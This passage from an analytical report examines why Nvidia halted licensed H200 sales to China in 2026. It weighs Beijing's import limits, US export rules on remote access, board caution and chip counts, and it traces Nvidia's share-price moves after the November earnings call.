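A week earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported that Chinese officials were preparing to let some companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, buy H200s. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a later Reuters summary of that report. The South China Morning Post had one source of its own for the planned easing (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*), but that source did not supply the 200,000 figure.

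On August 18, the Financial Times reported the first sizeable deliveries, citing two people. It reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. The United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the story.

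Reuters published its own count on November 6, carried as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Its claims rest on different numbers of people:

- Two people said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland.
- Three people said that China had let some chips in during recent months.
- One person said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.
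- Three people said that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Reuters does not say how much these groups overlap. The person who gave the figure of 10,000 per company may also be one of the Financial Times' two sources, so the November report may not independently confirm the August one.

| Count | Source | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
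| Licensed sales, quarter to July 26 | Nvidia filing | At most 33,000* | Under $0.9 billion |
| Licensed sales, quarter to October 25 | Kress on the earnings call | About 89,000* | $2.4 billion |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | Two unnamed people | About 20,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals | The Information | Under 200,000 | Under $5.4 billion |
| Stock in Hong Kong in November | Two unnamed people | About 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

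*Calculated from revenue at $27,000 per chip.

### Which of these numbers fit together

All the counts except the Hong Kong stockpile are consistent with each other. Nvidia's licensed H200 revenue over the two quarters was under $3.3 billion, which corresponds to at most about 122,000 chips at $27,000 each. That is below The Information's ceiling of 200,000 and well above the 20,000 that had reached ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August.

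It is harder to say who received the rest. If "several" companies means three to five, the deliveries described by Reuters' single source total 30,000 to 50,000 chips, worth $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion. The remainder could have gone to smaller buyers or to Hong Kong. Reuters did not report that all ten or so licensed companies received 10,000 chips each. Such deliveries would total 100,000 chips and $2.7 billion, which would fit Nvidia's revenue well, but that fit is not evidence that they took place.

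Nvidia may also have sold some of the 89,000 chips to Chinese companies that still cannot use them in mainland data centers. According to the Financial Times' sources, Chinese regulators had told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. If those sales had covered all 600,000 chips, the price would have been $4,000 per chip, or no more than about $5,500 with the earlier quarter's sales included, and neither is plausible for an H200.

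If Reuters' count is right, most of the stockpile must therefore be outside Nvidia's reported licensed sales. Nvidia records revenue when control of the chips passes to its customer, wherever they are stored, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse may still belong to Nvidia or may already count as sold. Accountants judge control by who holds title, who bears the loss if the chips are damaged or become unsellable, whether the customer has accepted them, and whether it now owes payment.

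**Nvidia may still own the chips.** If so, it would have recorded no revenue from them and would be carrying them in inventory at cost. If they cost Nvidia between a quarter and a half of their selling price, 600,000 of them would account for $4 billion to $8 billion of its $39.7 billion inventory. The inventory is large enough to include them, though Nvidia does not say how much of it is Hopper. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also supports this reading. It reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and many of these could be the same chips.

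The problem with this explanation is that the 25% tariff is not refundable. On chips valued at $16.2 billion, the duty would be about $4 billion. Nvidia has been absorbing the tariff, so paying that much on chips Beijing had not agreed to admit would have been a large risk. A lower customs value would reduce the bill, but probably not to a trivial sum.

**A customer may own them.** Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers, and Nvidia warns in its August filing that the end customer and shipping location can be in a different place from the direct customer's headquarters. A server maker could have bought H200s and moved them to Hong Kong for a Chinese client. But Nvidia would normally have recorded revenue on that sale, and $16 billion is too much to overlook. The sale could be missing from the $2.4 billion only if Nvidia did not classify it as a licensed sale to China,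 or if the contract delayed the transfer of control, for example until the chips cleared Chinese customs.

**The count of 600,000 may be wrong.** It comes from only two people, who may have included chips that Nvidia had set aside for China but not yet sent to Hong Kong. Kessler's testimony is another reason for doubt. If very few H200s had reached Hong Kong by July 14, almost all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the 115 days before Reuters published its story, or more than 5,000 a day. A US laboratory would have had to test each batch first. That is possible, since the laboratory may test only a sample, but Kessler's description of "trivial" would then have been out of date almost immediately.

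None of the reports says who owns the stock, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government answered Reuters' questions. Until someone identifies the owner, adding the 600,000 chips to Nvidia's sales or treating them as a loss Nvidia has yet to report is a mistake.

The $5.4 billion valuation in Prior's headline is also unreliable. Prior multiplies $27,000 per chip by estimated Chinese demand of 2 million chips and gets $5.4 billion instead of $54 billion. The headline then gives the wrong total as the value of the Hong Kong stockpile, which is a different quantity. The error is easier to miss because $5.4 billion happens to be the correct value of 200,000 chips, which The Information reported as the ceiling on Chinese approvals.

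### Beijing's import limits

Kress gave no reason for the halt. The explanation with the most direct support is that China would not admit the chips in volume. Nvidia had already said in its August filing, before the halt, that Chinese import restrictions were the reason it was shipping far less than its licences allowed.

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information reported that companies must explain why they need the Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one. It said officials wanted companies to train models on H200s but to prefer Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model. In November, Reuters' sources said Beijing still had not approved large-volume imports into the mainland.

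Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more buyers were receiving US licences but deliveries remained negligible. US licensing was therefore not the only constraint at that point, and probably not the main one.

Weak demand probably doesn't explain the halt in shipments. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. EconoTimes points out that this was a quoted price, not a completed sale. Higher memory prices may explain part of the increase. Still, sellers would struggle to triple their prices if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip.

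Beijing is keeping out chips that its own companies want. Karson Elmgren, research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, thinks this is because the Chinese government does not regard a short-term advantage as decisive. Prior quotes him describing it as "confident in its ability to replace US chips over the medium term". Each H200 it admits also takes a sale from a Chinese chipmaker that needs revenue and experienced customers to catch up.

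Elmgren infers this from Beijing's actions, but other motives would also explain them. Tiantian Wang of the Harbin Institute of Technology argues that domestic chips reduce the risk of foreign cyberattacks, which would be a reason to exclude American chips even if China expected to remain behind. Beijing's confidence may also be misplaced, because Chinese manufacturers still lack the lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) needed to make leading-edge chips at commercial scale.

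Beijing did let some H200s in, which suggests that it also sees drawbacks to refusing them. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term. Analysts in the same article called the easing a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve a shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers improved their own. That account is compatible with Elmgren's, because a government that expects to replace American chips eventually can still want a limited number of them now.

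The main weakness in blaming Beijing's restrictions for the halt is that they were already in place throughout the October quarter, when Nvidia made its largest licensed sales. Since the restrictions did not change, they cannot by themselves explain the fall from $2.4 billion to zero.

There are two possible explanations for the halt. Beijing may have approved a fixed batch of imports, and Nvidia may have stopped shipping once it had filled those orders, without any change in policy. Nvidia's licensed sales come to as many as 122,000 H200s over two quarters, a plausible size for such a batch given the ceiling of 200,000 reported by The Information. Alternatively, Hong Kong may have had no capacity for more chips. Regulators were steering buyers there, but Hong Kong cannot power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies that could neither run their chips there nor take them to the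 mainland would have had little reason to order more. Both explanations are consistent with the reporting, but no official or unnamed source has confirmed either.

### A harder line in Washington

The US government had also become less friendly to Nvidia's business in China by the time of the call. On November 16, the day before the call, it issued new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips abroad. It was reportedly preparing further measures to close routes Chinese firms use to obtain such chips. CBS News linked the heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales to the revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

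The US government could have stopped the H200 trade without announcing it. The January rule lets officials refuse an application that meets every condition, and they can also leave applications pending. The chips pass through the United States for testing, which gives the government physical access. Nvidia might also have stopped shipping on its own, if it expected officials to withdraw its licences and did not want to pay the tariff on chips it could no longer deliver. Huang had been the exception's most effective advocate, and after his departure the company had less reason to expect leniency.

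Washington might have ended the sales for these reasons, but the evidence that it did is almost entirely timing. The new rule deals with chips in foreign data centers, while the H200 licences cover exports to China. No one has reported that the Commerce Department suspended a licence, rejected an application for more H200s or told Nvidia to stop.

The timing may not fit the Washington explanation. Nvidia's forecast is weak evidence that licensed sales had largely ended by about the end of October, and a rule issued on November 16 could not have caused that unless Nvidia knew it was coming. The explanation is more plausible if Nvidia was still delivering chips in early November.

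The status of the licences would be a better test of this explanation. The case for it would be very strong if the Commerce Department had suspended them, but much weaker if they were still valid and Nvidia simply had no approved Chinese orders to fill.

### Caution on Nvidia's board

Alternatively, Nvidia's directors may have ended the sales because the risk was no longer worth the money. Technopolis News put the halt in the context of Huang's departure five days earlier and the new board committee on national security announced that same day.

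Nvidia had a good commercial case for stopping the shipments. The licensed sales brought in at most about 2% of its gross profit, even with a $2.4 billion quarter. The company had also opened an investigation into possible export control violations, and it later disclosed a review of certain shipments in Taiwan. A further violation could bring penalties and jeopardize its dealings with the US government. Directors in that position might well suspend a small, politically exposed business until they knew whether its paperwork was in order.

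Huang's absence would also have made the decision easier, because he had just spent months winning permission for the sales and would have been reluctant to give them up. Kress had been in charge for only five days and had much less personally invested in them.

But nobody at Nvidia has said that the board decided to stop the sales. The committee's existence shows that directors wanted closer oversight of exports, but they could have wanted that and still allowed licensed sales. The Taiwan review emerged only on December 4 and may not cover the H200. If the sales ended in October, they ended while Huang was still chief executive and before the board opened its investigation on November 8.

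### Weighing the explanations

The three explanations could all be partly right. Beijing's limits could have left Nvidia with few orders, and its directors could then have decided that the remaining business was not worth defending in Washington. In that case it would be hard to name a single cause, even with the company's internal records.

Beijing's limits are still the best-supported explanation for the halt. Nvidia described their effect in a regulatory filing, and several reports based on unnamed sources describe the same obstacle. Reuters' sources were still blaming Beijing on November 6, before Huang resigned and before the new US rule. They also said the Hong Kong chips were awaiting shipment to the mainland. If that was accurate, whoever owned the chips had not given up on delivering them less than two weeks before Kress announced the halt.

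That evidence makes Beijing the most likely reason that licensed sales stayed far below the licensed volume, but Beijing is a weaker explanation for the complete halt. The date of the last shipment would help explain the halt. The new US rule and a decision by the post-Huang leadership would both be much more credible explanations if shipments stopped in the week before the call, and less credible if they stopped in October.

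### Reactions from governments and buyers

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have explained the halt. The Reuters story on Kress's announcement quotes no American or Chinese officials and no customers. Reuters's own assessment was that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

Some earlier statements could easily be mistaken for reactions to the halt. On November 13, four days before Kress announced it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "consistently opposed the misuse of export control measures". Prior presents this as part of Beijing's denial that it had tried to compromise Huang, and the quoted words concern American export controls, not China's own limits on imports. An editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also about the Huang affair.

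The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Chinese agencies best placed to explain the import limits, have not done so. Neither responded to Reuters before its November 6 report, and neither did Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek or Tencent. The buyers may be staying quiet because they need Beijing's approval to import the chips and Washington's approval to buy them, so complaining publicly about either government could hurt them.

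It is also unclear whether the existing US licences remain valid. Stopping shipments does not by itself cancel a licence, and the January rule still allows companies to apply for new ones. AMD, whose MI325X is within the same performance limits, could still apply to sell to Chinese customers. Nvidia's decision to stop selling therefore does not close off the "contested loophole", contrary to what Technopolis News wrote.

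The Commerce Department does not normally publish decisions on individual licences, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it left Nvidia's licences in force. If they are still in force, Nvidia could resume deliveries once Beijing admitted more chips and the board agreed. If the department suspended or withdrew them, Nvidia would also need new approval from Washington.

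## China-linked sales that the $2.4 billion leaves out

Nvidia can still earn money from Chinese companies without shipping them licensed Hopper chips. Some of its products need no licence, and data centers outside China buy its advanced chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The $2.4 billion excludes both kinds of revenue, and Kress's statement that shipments had stopped did not apply to either.

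Chinese internet companies have ordered more than $35 billion worth of an Nvidia workstation card that needs no licence, but Nvidia will probably fill only a small part of those orders. Chinese companies' rentals of Nvidia chips abroad are probably worth much more to Nvidia at present than sales of the card, but a US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts those rentals.

### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

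The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers use. It is weaker than Nvidia's data center chips and falls within US export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards by October 20, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. Each card cost about $11,400.

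Kwon (2026) reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that the buyers want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. Chinese companies were reluctant to buy a similar card, the RTX 6000D, when Nvidia launched it in 2025, because they thought it cost too much for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued that card, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. The new orders are therefore probably due more to a shortage of computing power than to the merits of the RTX Pro 5500.

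Nvidia responded to news of the orders by blaming "outdated" export curbs, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). But supporters of the curbs could cite the same orders as evidence that the curbs work, since a company that could buy Nvidia's best data center chips would have little reason to order workstation cards.

### How many cards Nvidia can deliver

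None of these orders contributed to the October quarter. Nvidia planned to supply the first samples in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kwon.

Nvidia has also warned customers that it cannot guarantee delivery. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources expected "some tens of thousands" of cards, or roughly 1% of the orders, to arrive over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the period at four months. Both estimates can be right because the lower one covers only the start of production.

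| | Cards | Value at $11,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 3 million | About $35 billion |
| Orders from all Chinese customers | Over 6 million | About $70 billion |
| Nvidia's maximum worldwide output in 2027 | 3 million | $34 billion |
| 5% to 10% of all Chinese orders | 300,000 to 600,000 | $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion |
| 1% of all Chinese orders | 60,000 | $0.7 billion |

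Chinese customers have ordered twice as many cards as Nvidia expects it can make for the whole world in 2027. Production is unlikely to catch up quickly, because Nvidia will probably use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, which earns it far more.

The orders may also overstate what the customers need. Buyers who expect a supplier to ration a product often order more than they need, or place the same order with several distributors. They can cancel the excess later if their contracts allow it.

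A smaller purchase is better documented. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed on October 13 that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million at the price Reuters reported. It warned investors that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. Beijing could also obstruct the purchase, as it did with the H200.

### Where the cards fit in Nvidia's outlook

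Nvidia assumes no Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook, but the outlook could still include RTX Pro 5500 sales there, depending on how Nvidia classifies the card. Workstation products would ordinarily belong in Edge Computing, which the assumption does not cover. However, Chinese internet companies will presumably run many of the cards in data centers, and Nvidia could classify those sales as Data Center compute.

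The difference hardly matters for the fourth quarter, which ends on January 31 and so includes at most a month of commercial shipments. Even if Nvidia delivered the entire 1% by then, the cards would bring in about $0.7 billion, much less than the $3.9 billion margin of error on the outlook.

Over a longer period, the cards could replace some of the lost Hopper revenue. Filling 10% of all Chinese orders would bring in $6.8 billion, compared with $9.6 billion for a year of licensed sales at the October quarter's pace. Nvidia would gain less if making the cards took manufacturing capacity away from more profitable products.

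### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, US export controls applied to moving an advanced chip but generally not to using one remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could therefore pay a data center in Malaysia to run its software on one.

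The Chinese company generally could not own that chip without US permission, because the 2023 controls also cover Chinese companies' operations abroad. The bureau reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese customers therefore had a reason to rent from operators that were not Chinese-owned.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of Nvidia's board investigation, is suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The legal status of past rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

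### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same requirement applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider applications case by case.

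A "significant volume" is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power that the January rule on H200 exports also uses. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or about $20 million of chips at $27,000 each. ByteDance's reported delivery of 10,000 H200s would have been 13 times the threshold if the chips had been in a rented data center. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among sites that function as a single system.

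The rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. The owner, the operator or another party to the transfer must then obtain the licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on these systems, but it does not help a company that wants to train a large language model.

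Data center operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule's summary does not mention a signed certification.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

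Accounts of when the rule began differ because they refer to different steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 15, 2026 | Date on the Commerce Department's announcement |
| November 16, 2026 | The department files the text for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
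| February 17, 2027 | Deadline for data centers already serving Chinese companies |

Kress therefore spoke after the text was published but before it took effect. Data centers already above the threshold have until the February deadline to get a licence if they want to keep serving their Chinese customers. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new Nvidia chips.

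### The Jefferies estimate

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Nvidia is abandoning China after Jensen Huang's ouster* (November 2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times what licensed Hopper sales would bring in over a year at the October quarter's pace, about $9.6 billion. If the estimate is even roughly right, the rule matters much more to Nvidia than the halt that Kress announced.

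If Nvidia grows as expected, Jefferies' range would be 7% to 9% of its Data Center revenue in fiscal 2028, so it could lose the whole amount and still grow quickly. Nvidia's total revenue will be about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 if it meets its outlook. In August, before the rule, Kress expected growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to roughly $720 billion. Data Center would make up about $670 billion of that if it keeps its current 93% share.

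Any such forecast depends on assumptions about how much capacity Chinese companies would have rented, how much of it would have exceeded the threshold, and how many licences the Commerce Department will grant. The number of licences is especially hard to predict because officials reviewing applications case by case can approve most of them or hardly any.

Jefferies' estimate of $44 billion to $62 billion could be either the value of the sales at risk or the loss that would remain after Nvidia found other buyers. If it is the remaining loss, the existence of other buyers is no reason to discount it.

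The chip research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure is not comparable with Jefferies' range because cloud contracts also cover electricity, buildings and the operator's profit, and often last for several years. A delayed contract may still go ahead once the operator has a licence.

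### Whether other buyers would take the chips

Kress responded to concerns about the rule by saying that demand for Nvidia's newer chips exceeds supply. If a data center operator cancels an order because it can no longer serve a Chinese customer, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. Nvidia loses nothing if the new buyer pays the same price and takes the chips at about the same time.

The loss grows quickly if those conditions do not hold. These calculations treat Jefferies' range as the value of the sales at risk:

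| What happens to the affected chips | Loss at $44 billion | Loss at $62 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Others buy all of them at the same price | None | None |
| Others buy all of them for 10% less | $4.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Others buy 80% at the same price | $8.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Others buy half at the same price | $22 billion | $31 billion |
| Nobody else buys them | $44 billion | $62 billion |

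If Nvidia resold 80% of the chips, its loss would be close to a year of licensed Hopper sales at the low end of the range and somewhat larger at the high end.

Kress's argument is stronger for rented chips than it would be for the H200s. Chinese companies could not import Blackwell systems but could rent them abroad, and American customers want those systems too. Her August statement that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028 also supports her argument. She has a commercial reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia's growth and price increases are consistent with a shortage.

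Even during a chip shortage, however, other buyers may not all be ready for more chips. They need buildings, power and cooling first, and a site in Malaysia designed for a Chinese tenant does not give an American company more electricity in Virginia. The site's operator could look for a new tenant, but a smaller operator may have relied on its contract with a large Chinese company to borrow the money for the chips. Without that contract, it may be unable to buy them.

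The provision on the five countries makes it harder for Nvidia to find substitute buyers. A Malaysian company that wants the chips for Malaysian customers now also needs a licence. American cloud companies are exempt, so they are the easiest alternative buyers in the region. Selling to them could increase Nvidia's dependence on a few very large customers.

Nvidia has already been paid for the chips that operators have installed, so it does not lose those sales when a Chinese tenant leaves. But the operator will then offer the capacity to other customers, who may need fewer new chips. This effect should be small while demand exceeds supply. It would matter more if the AI building boom slowed, which is also when Nvidia would have the most trouble reselling canceled orders.

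The $130.0 billion outlook covers a quarter that ends before the February deadline, so the quarter to April 2027 will be a better test of how easily Nvidia can replace demand from Chinese tenants.

### Billing addresses and places of use

Nvidia's geographic figures cannot show how much of its revenue depends on these rentals. For fiscal 2025, the company sorted revenue by the customer's billing address. Singapore accounted for 18% of the total, or about $24 billion, but less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there. Customers used Singapore offices to handle invoices for chips shipped elsewhere.

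Nvidia said on its August 2025 earnings call that more than 99% of the Data Center compute revenue it billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. Some people have suspected from the large Singapore figure that most of the chips were going to China, but Nvidia's statement is good evidence against treating the whole figure as hidden Chinese sales. It does not rule out Chinese use, because an American cloud company can install chips in Asia and rent them to a Chinese customer.

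Sorting revenue by the customer's headquarters can also miss China-linked sales. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker buys Nvidia chips and builds them into servers for a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company installs the servers in Malaysia and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. Nvidia would record a sale to Taiwan because its direct customer is Taiwanese, and the developer in Beijing might not appear in its sales records.

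Nvidia can also record Chinese revenue from chips that nobody in China uses. For example, a computer maker headquartered in China might buy Nvidia chips for machines that it sells to customers in Europe.

Nvidia's outlook assumes no Data Center compute revenue "from China", but the company could still expect to sell chips to data centers outside China that have Chinese customers.

### The claim that 20% of revenue is China-linked

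Critics have claimed that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue is linked to China, which would be $23.2 billion for the October quarter. Licensed Hopper sales account for $2.4 billion of that, and the RTX Pro 5500 contributed nothing. The remaining $20.8 billion would have to come mostly from chips in foreign data centers, with smaller amounts from networking equipment, gaming chips and other products that Nvidia sells in China.

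Some of it could also come from smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. A Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) found over $3 billion of Chinese projects built around such chips.

Jefferies' estimate, which works out at $11 billion to $15.5 billion a quarter, suggests a lower total. Adding the licensed sales gives $13.4 billion to $17.9 billion, or about 12% to 15% of October-quarter revenue. Even this comparison favors the critics, because Jefferies was forecasting a year in which Nvidia expects much higher revenue. But the estimate may leave out rentals that the rule permits, including those for recommender systems and those under contracts below the threshold.

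The claim also looks high compared with older figures. A fifth of fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $85 billion, which is five times what Nvidia billed to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2025 and more than the $50 billion a year that Huang estimated for the whole Chinese market in November 2025. AI spending has grown a lot since then, so neither comparison disproves the claim, but both make 20% more plausible as a ceiling than as a typical quarter's share.

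The answer also depends on what counts as "China-linked". If a data center rents a quarter of its capacity to ByteDance, one analyst might count a quarter of its Nvidia chips, another might count all of them, and a third might count none because an American company owns the chips. Nvidia's revenue from the data center would be the same in each case.

The Commerce Department may soon have better information than investors do. Operators that want to keep large Chinese customers must apply for licences by February 17, and their applications should identify many of the biggest rentals. The department does not normally publish such applications, so the public may still have to rely on estimates.

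## How investors and analysts responded

Nvidia's shares rose 2% to 4% on the evening of November 17, then lost the whole gain within 15 minutes of the market opening the next morning. They closed on November 18 about 2.9% below their price before the results. No analyst appears to have changed an estimate or a price target (a forecast of the share price, usually a year ahead) because of the halt in licensed sales to China. Most commentary was about demand for AI chips and who would run the company.

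### Trading during the call

Nvidia's shares closed at $155.46 before the company published its results. At 4:25 p.m. Eastern time they were up 2.3% at $159.08 (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*). *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026), timestamped 4:38 p.m., reported a gain of more than 2%. By 5:40 p.m., during the earnings call, the gain had widened to 4%, according to *英伟达盘后股价涨幅扩大至4%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

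| Eastern time | Shares compared with the November 17 close |
|---|---|
| November 17, 4:25 p.m. | Up 2.3% |
| November 17, 5:40 p.m. | Up 4% |
| November 17, 6:49 p.m. | Up more than 4% |
| November 18, before 9:45 a.m. | Up more than 2.5% at one point |
| November 18, 9:45 a.m. | Down |
| November 18, close | Down about 2.9% |

These snapshots are too far apart to show how the shares moved in the minute when Kress spoke of China. She had made the remark by 6:37 p.m., when Technopolis News published its story on the halt. At 6:49 p.m., *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) still reported the shares up more than 4%, though Wheatley may have noted the price earlier. If the remark caused a drop, it was small or brief enough for these outlets to miss.

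The wider gain during the call doesn't mean investors welcomed the halt. Kress and board chair Harvey Jones also discussed many other topics, and after-hours trading is thin, so a few orders can move the price more than they would during the day.

### The reversal on November 18

The shares were falling by 9:45 a.m. the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价转跌，此前一度涨超2.5%* (2026). Nvidia fell 3.3% on November 19, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. It closed that day at $145.98, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), which implies a close of about $151 on November 18.

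The wider market does not explain that day's loss. The S&P 500 fell 0.23% and the Nasdaq Composite rose 0.42%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026), so Nvidia did about three percentage points worse than either. Xinhua also mentions the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting, which pointed to an interest rate rise in December. The Fed releases its minutes at 2 p.m., more than four hours after Nvidia's shares had turned negative, so the release did not start the decline.

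The halt may have caused the shares to fall, but the timing makes this less likely. The news had been public for almost 15 hours when the market opened, and the shares still rose at first. Large funds often wait for regular trading before they act, so a delayed reaction is possible, but it would require investors to have ignored the halt overnight and then sold because of it a few minutes after the opening.

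### From the call to early December

| Date | Closing price | News affecting the shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | $155.46 | Results and call, after the close |
| November 18 | About $151* | First full session after the call |
| November 19 | $145.98 | S&P 500 down 2.02%, Nasdaq down 2.25% |
| November 20 | About $125.50* | Report of an accounting inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission |
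| November 27 | $150.49 | Huang's return as chief executive that week |
| December 1 | $154.57 | Kress's remarks on the unfinished quarterly report |
| December 4 | About $139* | Notice that the quarterly report would be late |

*Calculated from reported percentage changes.

Much of the fall on November 19 was part of a broad decline in stocks, unlike the fall the next day. The shares lost 14% on Friday, November 20, and fell further that afternoon after Reuters reported the accounting inquiry, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). It was their seventh losing session in a row, over which Nvidia lost about $1.16 trillion in market value. MarketWatch attributed the decline mainly to Huang's resignation and the board's investigation, and mentioned older doubts about whether AI demand would last. It did not list the halt in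 licensed sales as a cause.

Huang then returned as chief executive, and the shares rose 31.5% in one day (*Nvidia-Aktie unter Druck*, a German market report, 2026). At one point they were almost 38% above their low of $124.50 (*Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%*, another German report, 2026), which implies a peak of nearly $172. By November 27 they had lost a good part of the rebound, closing at $150.49 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Rise 19.88% From Nov. 20 Close Ahead of Senate Hearing*, 2026). They closed at $154.57 on December 1 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average*, 2026).

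Nvidia disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls on December 4. Its shares fell 8% that day, the largest loss in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to *Nvidia-Aktie -8%* (2026). They ended the week about 11% below their price before the November results. Most of the large moves in that period have an obvious cause other than licensed chip sales.

### How far the shares had already fallen

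Outlets put the decline before the results at 24%, 28% or 36%. All three figures can describe the same fall, measured from different starting points.

The 36% fall is measured from the stock's record high. *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026) gives that high as $243.37, in early October, and $155.46 is 36% lower. Oreskovic said the fall happened "in the past month", but EconoTimes reports that the record closing price was on October 6, six weeks before the results.

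The 24% figure is consistent with the decline since the end of October. According to an EconoTimes headline, the October 30 close was 14.5% below the record, which implies a price of roughly $205 to $208. A drop from that range to $155.46 is 24% or 25%.

The 28% figure comes from a headline on 24/7 Wall St., which published Phillips's story. If the figure is measured to the November 17 close, the starting price was about $216. The shares fell past that level in October, but the headline doesn't give a starting date.

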